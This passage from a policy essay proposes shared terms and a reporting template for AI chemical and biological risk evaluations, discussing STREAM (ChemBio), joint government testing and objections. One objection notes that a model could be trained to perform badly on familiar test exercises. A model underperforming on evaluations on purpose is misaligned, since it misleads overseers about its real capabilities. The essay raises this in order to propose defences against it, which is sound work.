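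For biology, Anterola and colleagues offer the common minimum only as a target, because the measurements it needs do not exist. They aim it at mass-casualty attacks because the companies' thresholds do, and they warn that it would miss much smaller attacks that California's law covers. A company could therefore stay below the minimum and still have a catastrophic risk to report under that law. Severity bands could at least make clear which attacks the minimum is meant to cover.

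The least ambitious attempt, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), may also be the most practical. It proposes a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological tests, without telling them which tests to run. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes it as a checklist written in consultation with people from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has a version number and a narrow subject, so it meets two of the requirements. However, according to Gupta and colleagues, no single model report had satisfied all the criteria.

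Governments have also started to test models together. The Forum's appendix includes a 2024 joint assessment of OpenAI's o1 model by the American and British AI institutes. If the two governments can agree on how to test a model, they can probably also agree on terms for the attacker and the baseline.

### Objections

Some people reasonably worry that a standard written too early would fix attention on one scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 taxonomy covers only language models, but by July 2026 the Forum was concerned with AI agents that operate biological tools. A vocabulary built around a novice using a chatbot would have become dated in those 19 months. Releasing the standard in numbered versions reduces the problem but does not remove it, because companies put most effort into the scenarios that everyone will compare. The custodian could require each developer to add at least one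 scenario of its own that the standard list does not cover. Those scenarios would also provide material for the next version.

Precise terms may also invite gaming. A company could test only the reference actor whom its model helps least, or train the model to perform badly on a familiar exercise. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised this risk for benchmarks in general. But vague terms are even easier to game, because a company can redefine them without changing the model. A better defence than vagueness is to publish the definitions, keep the test materials secret, change the exercises regularly, and let someone other than the developer choose which reference actor to test.

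Some parts of the vocabulary are more likely to help attackers than others. Knowing that "reference actor 2" has a biology degree wouldn't help anyone plan an attack, and the confidentiality rule would keep the stage-by-stage estimates private. Cases between these two will sometimes be hard to judge. Even a list of numbered scenarios shows which attacks experts take seriously, so the public descriptions should stay as general as the ones in the template.

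The hardest obstacle is that some of the companies and governments that would have to adopt precise terms benefit from vague ones. A company with a vague threshold can release a model without breaking a promise. A government may not want to say exactly how much harm would provoke a response, because an enemy could then plan an attack just below that level. Neither is likely to become more precise just because a shared vocabulary is well written.

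Governments could, however, keep their intentions vague and still adopt common terms for measurement. Agreeing on how to count serious injuries does not reveal how a state would respond to them. Companies need more pressure to adopt shared terms, and existing law applies little. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, as Anterola and colleagues note, but not for missing a shared minimum. Regulators could ask for a completed template with every safety report, and insurers or large customers could ask for one before signing a contract. A company could still call its model's uplift "modest", but it would have to report the numbers as well.
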